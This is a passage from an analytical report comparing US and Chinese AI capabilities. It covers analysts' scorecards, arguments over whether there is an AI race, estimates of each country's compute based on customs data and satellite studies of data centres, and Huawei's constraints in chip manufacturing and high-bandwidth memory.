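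If the United States leads by three points on wafer manufacturing, counting that factor twice would turn China's one-point lead into a two-point American one. A three-point lead is plausible because Chan and colleagues put Chinese chips roughly two generations behind. Someone who thinks electricity is the main constraint could instead count power supply twice, which would extend China's lead. Policy support is an odd factor to include because government-funded factories and power plants already raise a country's scores on other factors.

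Adding up scores also assumes that a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. A country with 10 for power and 2 for chips has the same total as a country with 6 for each, but the second can probably run far more AI. Under the *Global Times*'s barrel rule, the first country would score 2 and the second 6.

The choice of factors matters as much as the weights. Morgan Stanley's chief economic strategist published a different scorecard nine months earlier. Zentner (2026), in *Who is leading the global AI race?*, gave these scores:

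| Factor | United States | China |
|---|---:|---:|
| Talent | 4 | 3.5 |
| Government policy | 4 | 4.5 |
| Private investment | 5 | 3 |
| Models | 4.5 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 |
| Scaling capacity | 3.5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **25** | **22** |

The United States wins on this list, where the totals are simple sums. It leads by two points on private investment, which is not among the nine factors in the other comparison. Zentner combines chips, data centres and electricity into "scaling capacity", the factor closest to the argument about power, and puts China half a point ahead. The two countries would tie only if this factor counted seven times as much as each of the others. But she also writes that the United States has better access to advanced chips and more than 60% of the world's data centre capacity, so splitting the factor into three would probably help the United States.

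Banks publish these comparisons to inform investors and to win business from them. Chan and colleagues recommend shares in two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Iluvatar, and their report discloses that Morgan Stanley does, or seeks to do, business with companies it covers. The scores are also subjective, so a one-point margin is best read as a tie.

### From inputs to an overall lead

People in this debate often conflate three claims: that China now leads in some of the things AI needs, that it is growing faster, and that it will lead in AI as a whole.

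China leads in some inputs. Yew and Wen report that it generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025, and its advantage in manufacturing is hard to dispute. How much these leads help depends on what is in short supply. TIME describes energy as the input where the United States is least competitive, but says that a lack of chips is holding Chinese AI back for now. The chip shortage was still holding it back in November 2026, when *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

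China is also adding electricity faster than the United States, but that doesn't necessarily mean its compute is growing faster. According to AllMind's summary, Bernstein forecasts that China will go from about one-seventh of American computing power to parity by 2035. To close that gap in ten years, China's total would have to multiply by about 2.4 each year if America's doubled each year. In another Bernstein scenario, China ends up with more than three times as much computing power as the United States, but this assumes an American electricity shortage and so can't be evidence that one will occur.

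The claim that China will lead overall is a forecast, and its supporters differ on the date. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds data centres in the United States, has predicted that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. Li Cheng, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, and two co-authors put the United States well ahead in chips and infrastructure and China ahead in energy and applications, as Chow (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post*. They describe the gap in models as "a manageable range". They think China could end American dominance within 10 to 20 years, or between 2036 and 2046.

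Analysts disagree even about who is ahead now. Li sees a clear Chinese lead in applications, but Rhodium Group puts the United States and its partners ahead there. Six commentators scored the race for the *Wall Street Journal* at the end of 2025, and all put the United States ahead, according to one of them in *The AI competition as a football* (2026).

Li's timetable leaves the United States at least a decade to build power plants, which weakens an argument that depends on grids taking decades to build. The IEA estimates that a transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years, and some developers avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. The *Global Times* itself describes an Amazon site in Texas with a private 7.65-gigawatt gas plant. China has put large sums of state money into semiconductors since 2014, but its AI chips are still about two generations behind.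 Advanced chipmaking may be at least as slow to build up as a power grid.

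## The case against treating it as a race

Forecasts of who will lead in AI assume that being ahead is what matters. Several scholars doubt this, for separate reasons. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the two countries are competing but that inventing the best AI won't decide the outcome. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks the idea of a race is largely American, and dangerous. The objection for solar power is different, because a country that buys cheap panels gains when another country succeeds in making them.

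### Using AI widely

Ding studies *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through an economy. Diffusion matters most for a *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or the computer, which has uses in nearly every industry. Such a technology greatly raises a nation's productivity only when ordinary firms reorganise their work around it, which takes decades and many trained engineers. Inventions spread between countries faster than those skills do, so a country can grow faster than one that invents more.

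If AI raises its users' output by 12% in one country but only one in ten workers uses it, national output rises by about 1.2%. If a rival's weaker AI raises its users' output by only 10% but four in ten workers use it, the rival's national output rises by 4%.

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* draws on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). Germany led in chemicals before the First World War and Japan in consumer electronics in the 1980s. Ding argues that neither became the leading economy, because American firms spread machine tools, and later computers, through more industries. He expects AI to follow the same course, in what the *South China Morning Post* called a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades in an interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026).

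The Chinese government has a programme that fits this theory well. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guideline, which promotes AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) gives the target penetration rate for "intelligent terminals" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) as above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A later plan for manufacturing, translated into English by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, adds a target of 1,000 model companies for others to copy.

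However, a penetration rate is a poor measure of productivity. A factory worker whose new phone has an AI assistant might count towards the 70% without producing any more than before.

The argument does not clearly favour China. In a 2023 paper, Ding found that China is much worse at diffusion than most people assume, according to Lawfare. In December 2024 he still called it "very much a fast follower" in AI (EIG, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, 2024). Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3% in the United States. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* converts these shares into about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. But researchers at CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, think China is spreading AI through its society faster. That would fit Microsoft's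 figures if China started from a lower level.

Productivity data would be a better test than user counts. Ding's argument would be much stronger if output per worker rose fastest in the country where adoption was widest, in retail, farming and machinery as well as software, even though another country had the best models. So far, most of the evidence covers who uses AI rather than how much they gain from it.

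Wide adoption also depends on compute, because running a model for more users takes more chips. AI Plus includes measures to expand China's supply of compute. The chip shortage that Tencent and Alibaba complained of in November 2026 could slow adoption as well as the training of better models.

### Who is racing

Many American executives and officials describe a race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, or to *superintelligence*, which would far exceed them. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) disputes that China is in this race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

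*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, reports that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near, that its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds that AI Plus does not mention AGI and that Beijing has not gathered the country's compute in one place, which a serious state effort would need.

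Transformer also describes how American companies have used the idea of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

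The claim that China isn't racing needs some qualification. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and CSET says that China has not given up on it. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, sees Chinese developers racing in other ways, on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into machines. Di Dongsheng, a Chinese scholar, urges his country to compete with American AI for customers in third countries (*China's AI Strategy*).

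The case for withholding chips doesn't depend on China's intentions. If a Chinese company builds a model that can break into computer networks, the Chinese government can use it even if nobody in Beijing was aiming for superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is therefore a stronger argument against an American crash programme to reach superintelligence first than against limiting what China can build.

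### Safety and agreements

Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race to superintelligence. The United States might lose, fear of losing might start a war, and either country might build a system it can't control. A race makes losing control more likely because it takes time and money away from *alignment*, the work of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. It also makes rivals less willing to share safety research. Cautious developers may then have to choose between doing less safety work and letting the least cautious developer win.

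Some American policy already accepts more risk in exchange for speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in an order for the military to adopt AI faster, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). The rhetoric affects China too. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that Washington's stated aim of "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards, according to Transformer.

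But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the real race is between American companies, and an agreement with China wouldn't stop those companies from cutting corners to compete with one another. It would mainly remove one of the companies' arguments against regulation. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a model of a race in which every firm might prefer to slow down but none can easily do so alone. In the model, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too. Making such a commitment credible is probably harder between governments that distrust each other than between companies under the same law.

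Some people see the same dangers as a reason for the United States to stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time to get safety right, and Anthropic argues much the same. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if the American government were willing to use its lead to improve safety, and if China let itself fall behind without attacking first.

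The two governments have since agreed to talk. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. They did not discuss chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, both sides announced an incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official texts, which are nearly identical, except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", for the subject.

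Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The arrangement includes no commitment to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). As of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

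Talk of a race has evidently not prevented every agreement. But a hotline is a modest agreement, and the United States and the Soviet Union had one for decades while they built more nuclear weapons. The critics' view would look much stronger if the two governments agreed to limit how they train or use the most powerful models and let each other check compliance.

### Whether a lead would last

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that an AI race has no finish line because knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and did not publish its methods. DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later.

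Those who argue that technological leads leak away acknowledge that some last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and EUV lithography, because these technologies require huge investment and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. The American lead in compute rests on machines of this kind, so the leakage argument works well for algorithms but much less well for chips.

Anthropic argues that a lead might also compound if AI automates research. The think tank IAPS says in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the advantage could then become industrial and eventually military. Arbel and Tokson instead expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the final bottlenecks. They think the rival would catch up soon after its own AI began to improve itself.

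The delay before China caught up could still matter a great deal, because each month of lead is worth more when research moves faster. The advantage would shrink again only if leaks also sped up or progress slowed. If American models stay only several months ahead while AI does more and more of the research, that will be evidence against a compounding lead.

Military uses make even a temporary lead valuable. Both countries can benefit from the same medical discovery, but a better cyberweapon makes one side safer by making the other less safe. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* accepts that a government preparing for a war fought with AI has good reason to guard its best systems closely. Ding and Allan Dafoe argued in *Engines of Power* (2023) that general-purpose technologies change armies slowly, through the wider economy, as electricity did. That may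 be true of logistics and manufacturing, but a model that finds software vulnerabilities can be useful to an attacker within days.

Rendall and colleagues think the military stakes make racing more dangerous, since a country that expects to become defenceless has a reason to strike first. This is a serious objection to seeking a decisive advantage, but a weaker objection to keeping a modest lead or refusing to sell chips that would help a rival gain a lead.

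### Cheap panels for everyone

Solar panels are a better example of shared gains because one country's panels work just as well when its neighbour installs more. *The China "Solar Dominance" Panic*, a Substack essay, defends China's cheap panels against the OECD's complaint that subsidies have distorted the industry. Chinese manufacturers compete so hard that some sell at a loss, and buyers around the world benefit. Each fall in price makes solar cheaper than fossil fuel in more places, especially poorer countries where capital is scarce. Any reduction in emissions helps every country, whoever made the panels.

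If a country buys five gigawatts of panels and the price falls by ten cents a watt, it saves $500 million. Much of that may come out of the manufacturers' revenue, so Chinese shareholders and taxpayers would in effect be paying for part of another country's power supply. Rival manufacturers also lose revenue. A reader of the essay asked whether cheap Chinese panels also prevent poorer countries from building their own solar factories, a harm that the price would not reflect.

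The essay offers thin evidence for the gains, including a colleague's remark that cheap Chinese panels are bringing electricity to rural Tanzania for the first time. Better evidence would compare fuel imports, electricity prices and solar output in countries that import the panels, before and after panel prices fell. Large savings on fuel would support the argument, but little change in what households pay would suggest that someone else was keeping most of the benefit.

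Dependence on one supplier is the main risk. By the essay's figures, China holds 80 to 95% of each stage of the solar supply chain, and it could refuse to sell panels or the wafers and cells that other countries' module factories need. The author treats China's spare factories as a reserve that protects buyers from shortages, but they can do so only while Beijing allows exports.

An embargo on solar panels would do less immediate harm than one on gas, because existing panels would keep generating. A country that has 50 gigawatts of solar and imports five more each year would miss out on only the five new gigawatts in a year without imports. The harm would be greater in a country counting on new solar to meet fast-growing demand, including from data centres.

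## How much AI computing power each country has

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. IFP puts the American share at roughly 75%. ChinaTalk cites a world total of 20 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's percentages would put about 14.4 million of those in the United States, two million in China and 3.6 million elsewhere.

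### Following chips through customs

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan and cross a border on the way to a data centre, either alone or inside a server, so customs offices record them. Epoch AI's imports database, described in *AI chips*, combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. The estimate of China's share depends heavily on the production data, because Huawei chips made and installed in China never pass through customs.

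Customs records give only a rough measure of each country's AI computing power. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* tracks AI hardware through three customs codes, which also cover ordinary servers and computer parts and miss some AI products. Under those codes, China and Hong Kong imported about $80 billion of goods in the first seven months of 2025, compared with $130 billion for the United States. That is more than 60% of the US total by value, but the equivalent figure for computing power is far lower, probably because much of the Chinese total is ordinary equipment, or parts that factories build into computers for export. Estimating national shares therefore requires separating AI chips from the other goods.

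Importing and exporting countries don't always record the same trade in the same way either. In July 2025 American customs put $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under one of the three codes, while Taiwanese customs put $3.9 billion of exports under it. The totals for all three codes were almost the same ($12.9 billion and $13.3 billion), so officials were mostly classifying the same goods differently. The mismatch is worse for Malaysia's trade with China. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Malaysia's records therefore omit more than 80% of the trade that China recorded.

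Some of the compute counted as Chinese-made uses chips manufactured in Taiwan. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says that Huawei used a proxy company to get about three million logic dies from TSMC, in breach of export rules. Those dies could provide as much compute as a million H100s.

### Where chips sit, who owns them and who uses them

ChinaTalk took a different approach and added up China's compute by source:

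| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The first three rows cover chips in China and add up to 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total, close to Epoch AI's figure of 10%. China's share rises to 14% if remotely accessed chips are included, and falls to 7% if smuggled and rented chips are both excluded.

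ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. A second ChinaTalk article is a better check because it estimates China's computing power from the amount needed to train and run the country's models. The two authors compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million.

American firms probably own an even larger share of the world's AI compute than the 72% located on American soil, because they also build data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Other American companies, such as SpaceX and the cloud provider CoreWeave, also own large numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* draws on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large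 purchases. Its Chinese category covers private companies as well as the state, but leaves out smuggled chips.

The companies that develop the best-known models often own very few chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, mainly from the big cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute each company was using in December 2025: 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. By these estimates, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together used more compute than ChinaTalk estimated for all of China, including rented chips, although the ranges overlap.

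### Horinger and Colossus 2

A single site is easier to check than a national total. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's compute from satellite images.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that its buildings probably don't hold AI chips, which need far more cooling than ordinary servers. In the other two zones, Cottier and Bye found four apparently finished buildings with dense cooling equipment. They estimated from the type, size and number of cooling units that these four buildings have 286 megawatts of IT power.

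Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. A building with cooling towers may still be empty, but one image showed what looked like water vapour above a tower, and others showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when the blades are moving. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also counts each building at 76% of its capacity, the reported share of racks in use in the area, which leaves 170 megawatts in operation.

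The last step, estimating chips from power, is less direct. Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each counted as 0.76 H100e, and 8,000 older 910B chips. The total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre in the world by compute. Its computing power is better documented because SpaceX disclosed its chips in a stock-market filing. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing describes two clusters of 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors each and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. At about 2.5 H100e each, those 440,000 chips equal 1.1 million H100e. The cooling equipment visible from above could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines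 about 900, both close to Epoch AI's final estimate of 946.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compute (H100e) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power (megawatts) | 170 | 946 |
| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Projected compute (H100e) | 141,000 in early 2028 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute and 18% of its power. Even at the top of the confidence interval, it would have only about an eighth of the compute. The power figures are less certain, and another Epoch AI page lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts. The cost figures are weak evidence of what Huawei paid, because both work out to about $38 million per megawatt and so were probably calculated with the same standard ratio.

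According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 was a Google site with computing power equivalent to 80,000 H100 chips. China's Horinger site reached about the same capacity two years later. The world record has doubled every seven months since the first Colossus opened in September 2024.

Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But they estimate that Horinger had used 11% of Huawei's stock of 910C chips by August, so most of China's compute must be elsewhere. The 14-to-one gap between the two countries' largest sites therefore exaggerates the national gap, which is about seven to one. The gap between the largest sites is a better guide to how much compute a developer can put into a single training run.

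### Sugon 8000 and the official totals

Sugon 8000, in Zhengzhou, is China's first "fully homegrown" cluster of 100,000 AI processors, according to *GT Economic Investigates* (Li, 2026), the *Global Times* report on its visit to the site. The cluster had been running for more than a month by late August 2026. Its hall covers only about 2,000 square metres, and the processors sit in a liquid that carries away their heat.

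The cluster's total compute depends on how powerful its processors are as well as how many it has. If each one matched Huawei's 910C, the total would be 76,000 H100e, slightly below Horinger's. If each matched the average chip sold by the Chinese designer Hygon, based on ChinaTalk's figures, the total would be about 17,000 H100e. Li also reports that the cluster could meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for tokens if it did only inference. That figure is more useful for judging what the cluster can do, but the calculation behind it isn't published.

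The Chinese government publishes national totals, but in *exaflops*, meaning quintillions (10¹⁸) of arithmetic operations per second. One of ChinaTalk's readers cited an official speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. The H100e equivalent depends on the length of the numbers in those operations:

- With 8-bit numbers, 1,590 exaflops is about 0.8 million H100e.
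- With 16-bit numbers, it is about 1.6 million.
- With 32-bit numbers, it is about 3.2 million.

If officials used 16-bit numbers, their figure would fit ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e in China, but this doesn't prove that they did.

Official totals also differ in what they cover. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a government target of 300 exaflops of national computing capacity for 2025, measured in 32-bit numbers. The figure in the speech is more than five times as large, even though it covers only AI and the target covers all computing. A change from 32-bit to shorter numbers could account for much of the difference, so plotting the two figures on one graph would show a fivefold jump that may not have happened.

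China aims to reach 9,800 exaflops of AI compute by 2030, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), an article on a small AI news site. If this target uses the same units as the speech, China's AI compute would have to grow by about 44% a year. The world's stock has grown much faster, multiplying by 3.3 each year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), so China could meet its target and still fall further behind.

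### Who is spending more

American companies are also investing more. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, put their investment at four to five times that of their Chinese counterparts. This figure is rough, but it is consistent with the gap in AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Most of that is rent, so adding it to the cloud companies' capital spending would count many of the same chips twice.

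Comparisons based on company accounts probably overstate the American advantage. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that the biggest tenant of China's data centres does not file the annual report that American regulators require of listed companies, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. Such comparisons can also miss state-backed money. Hart reports plans to invest $532 billion over five years to meet the 2030 target. That is about $106 billion a year, twice OpenAI's compute spending for 2026, though it is planned rather than actual spending.

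Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres, used for AI and other purposes, and put their capacity at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. China has more than 40% as much data centre capacity as the United States but only about 14% as much AI compute. The 40% figure is uncertain because earlier published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15, but the gap between the two percentages suggests that China is much shorter of advanced chips than of data centre space.

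### Whether the gap is closing

The Federal Reserve's study includes a history of large AI clusters, based on Epoch AI's data. Converted to H100e, it shows how the two countries' known clusters have grown:

| Date | China (thousand H100e) | United States (thousand H100e) | China as a share of the US | Difference (thousand H100e) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January 2020 | 7 | 7 | 102% | 0 |
| December 2022 | 46 | 76 | 61% | 30 |
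| December 2023 | 55 | 250 | 22% | 195 |
| December 2024 | 353 | 929 | 38% | 576 |
| July 2025 | 363 | 1,416 | 26% | 1,053 |

China started level with the United States in AI computing power but fell far behind. Its known compute grew more than sixfold in 2024, which narrowed the gap in relative terms, but the absolute gap nearly tripled that year.

These clusters hold only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's compute, and the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify. China's apparent slowdown in 2025 may partly reflect greater secrecy. Epoch AI's May 2025 figure of 15% for China's share of cluster performance covers only known clusters, while its newer estimate of 10% covers chips, so the difference between them does not show that China's share fell.

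The sources of new chips suggest that China's share is more likely to fall than rise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of compute in China, at least by performance on paper. Yet Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Unless smaller Chinese designers or foreign suppliers make up the difference, China's share of new compute will be smaller than its current 10% share of the world's stock. Even if both countries' stocks grew 3.3-fold in a year, keeping the ratio at seven to one, the gap would widen from about 12 million to 41 million H100e.

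Hidden chips could change the ratio, but China would need another 12.4 million H100e to match the United States. That equals more than 16 million of Huawei's 910C chips, and Huawei had sold about 907,000 by the end of March 2026. If every chip in the rest of the world were secretly in China, it would still have 39% as much compute as the United States. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is less than a million H100e above its median. The top of ChinaTalk's range for all Chinese compute, including rented chips, is a third of the American total.

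Legal sales could narrow the ratio more quickly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences granted by BIS, the US export control agency, between December 2025 and May 2026. The records list the chips as approved but not shipped. If all of them arrived and each was as powerful as an H100, China's stock would grow by more than 40%, and the American lead would shrink from about 7:1 to 5:1.

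## Whether China can make enough AI chips of its own

China can rely on American chips only while both governments allow the trade, so its long-term supply depends on its own factories. Huawei designs most of the AI chips those factories make. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is nearly twice the computing power of all the Nvidia and AMD chips that, by ChinaTalk's count, China had legally bought. By that modest standard China already makes enough, but Huawei's expected output is less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia will make.

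Huawei trails in both the number of chips and the power of each one, and the two gaps multiply:

| 2026 estimates | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9× |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6× |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26× |

Huawei makes 25% as many AI chips as Nvidia, and its average chip has 15% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

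### Transistors, dies and yields

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips, fits 224 million, so Huawei's designers can fit about half as many transistors in the same area. SMIC's next process should increase density by only 20%, and TSMC is moving to denser processes too. Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last until 2030.

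Better lithography machines would help most, but Epoch AI thinks Chinese-made equivalents of ASML's EUV machines probably won't arrive until after 2030. Until then, SMIC has to make its finest patterns by exposing the same layer several times with older machines, which is slow and expensive. Huawei has created its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign equipment. SiCarrier had raised $2.8 billion by September 2025, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

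Larger dies would compensate, at the cost of *yield*, the share of dies that work. If defects land at random, yield falls exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. This may be why Huawei shrank its AI dies. The Ascend 910C of 2025 has two dies of about 665 mm², and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². At that defect rate, the formula gives yields of about 18% for the larger dies and 35% for the smaller ones. These figures are illustrative because SMIC doesn't publish its yields. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that yields for chips of this class are below 50% at SMIC and 90% at TSMC.

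The 950's smaller dies make it slower than the 910C. It has about half the H100's processing speed, while the 910C has about three-quarters. McGuire saw this drop as a possible sign that most or all of Huawei's earlier dies had come from TSMC, and that SMIC was struggling to replace them.

Low yields make each chip expensive, but the supply of memory currently limits how many Huawei can make. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 of them. They estimated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs that year. Even those would equal only 3.8 million H100e, about a sixth of Nvidia's output.

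### Foreign memory and the shortage of HBM

Many of Huawei's chips so far were designed in China but made abroad. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. A 910C needs two logic dies and the older 910B needs one, so these chips used roughly two million dies. Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC through a proxy, enough in principle to make all of them.

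The memory came mostly from South Korea. China acquired 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including seven million in the month between the announcement of the rule and its enforcement. A 910C takes eight such stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026:

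| Ascend chip, 2026 | Number | Source of memory | Approximate H100e |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Remaining Korean stockpile, stretched by smuggling | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

About a third of the chips, and more than 40% of the compute, therefore depend on foreign memory. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are highly speculative. Half of the chips use no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which limits their performance. The 950PR moves data at half the speed of the 910C. It is still suited to reading a user's request, but is much worse at generating the answer.

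Forecasts differ mainly in how they treat memory. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make only 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is almost the same, partly because it uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of memory production. Epoch AI's total rises to 1.5 million when it adds chips with HBM from other sources. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei also expects to ship 1.5 million.

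McGuire assumed how many chips Huawei would make without modelling the memory they would need. His median was one million in 2026, up from 400,000 in 2025. The 2025 figure was probably too low. He attributed an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for that year to SemiAnalysis, but Patel and colleagues put production at 805,000. But even in his high scenario, Huawei has only 4 or 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

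#### Why memory binds first

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage would be much larger than 26-fold. Epoch AI divides it into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the amount of compute it gets from each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total compute | about 200× | about 100× |

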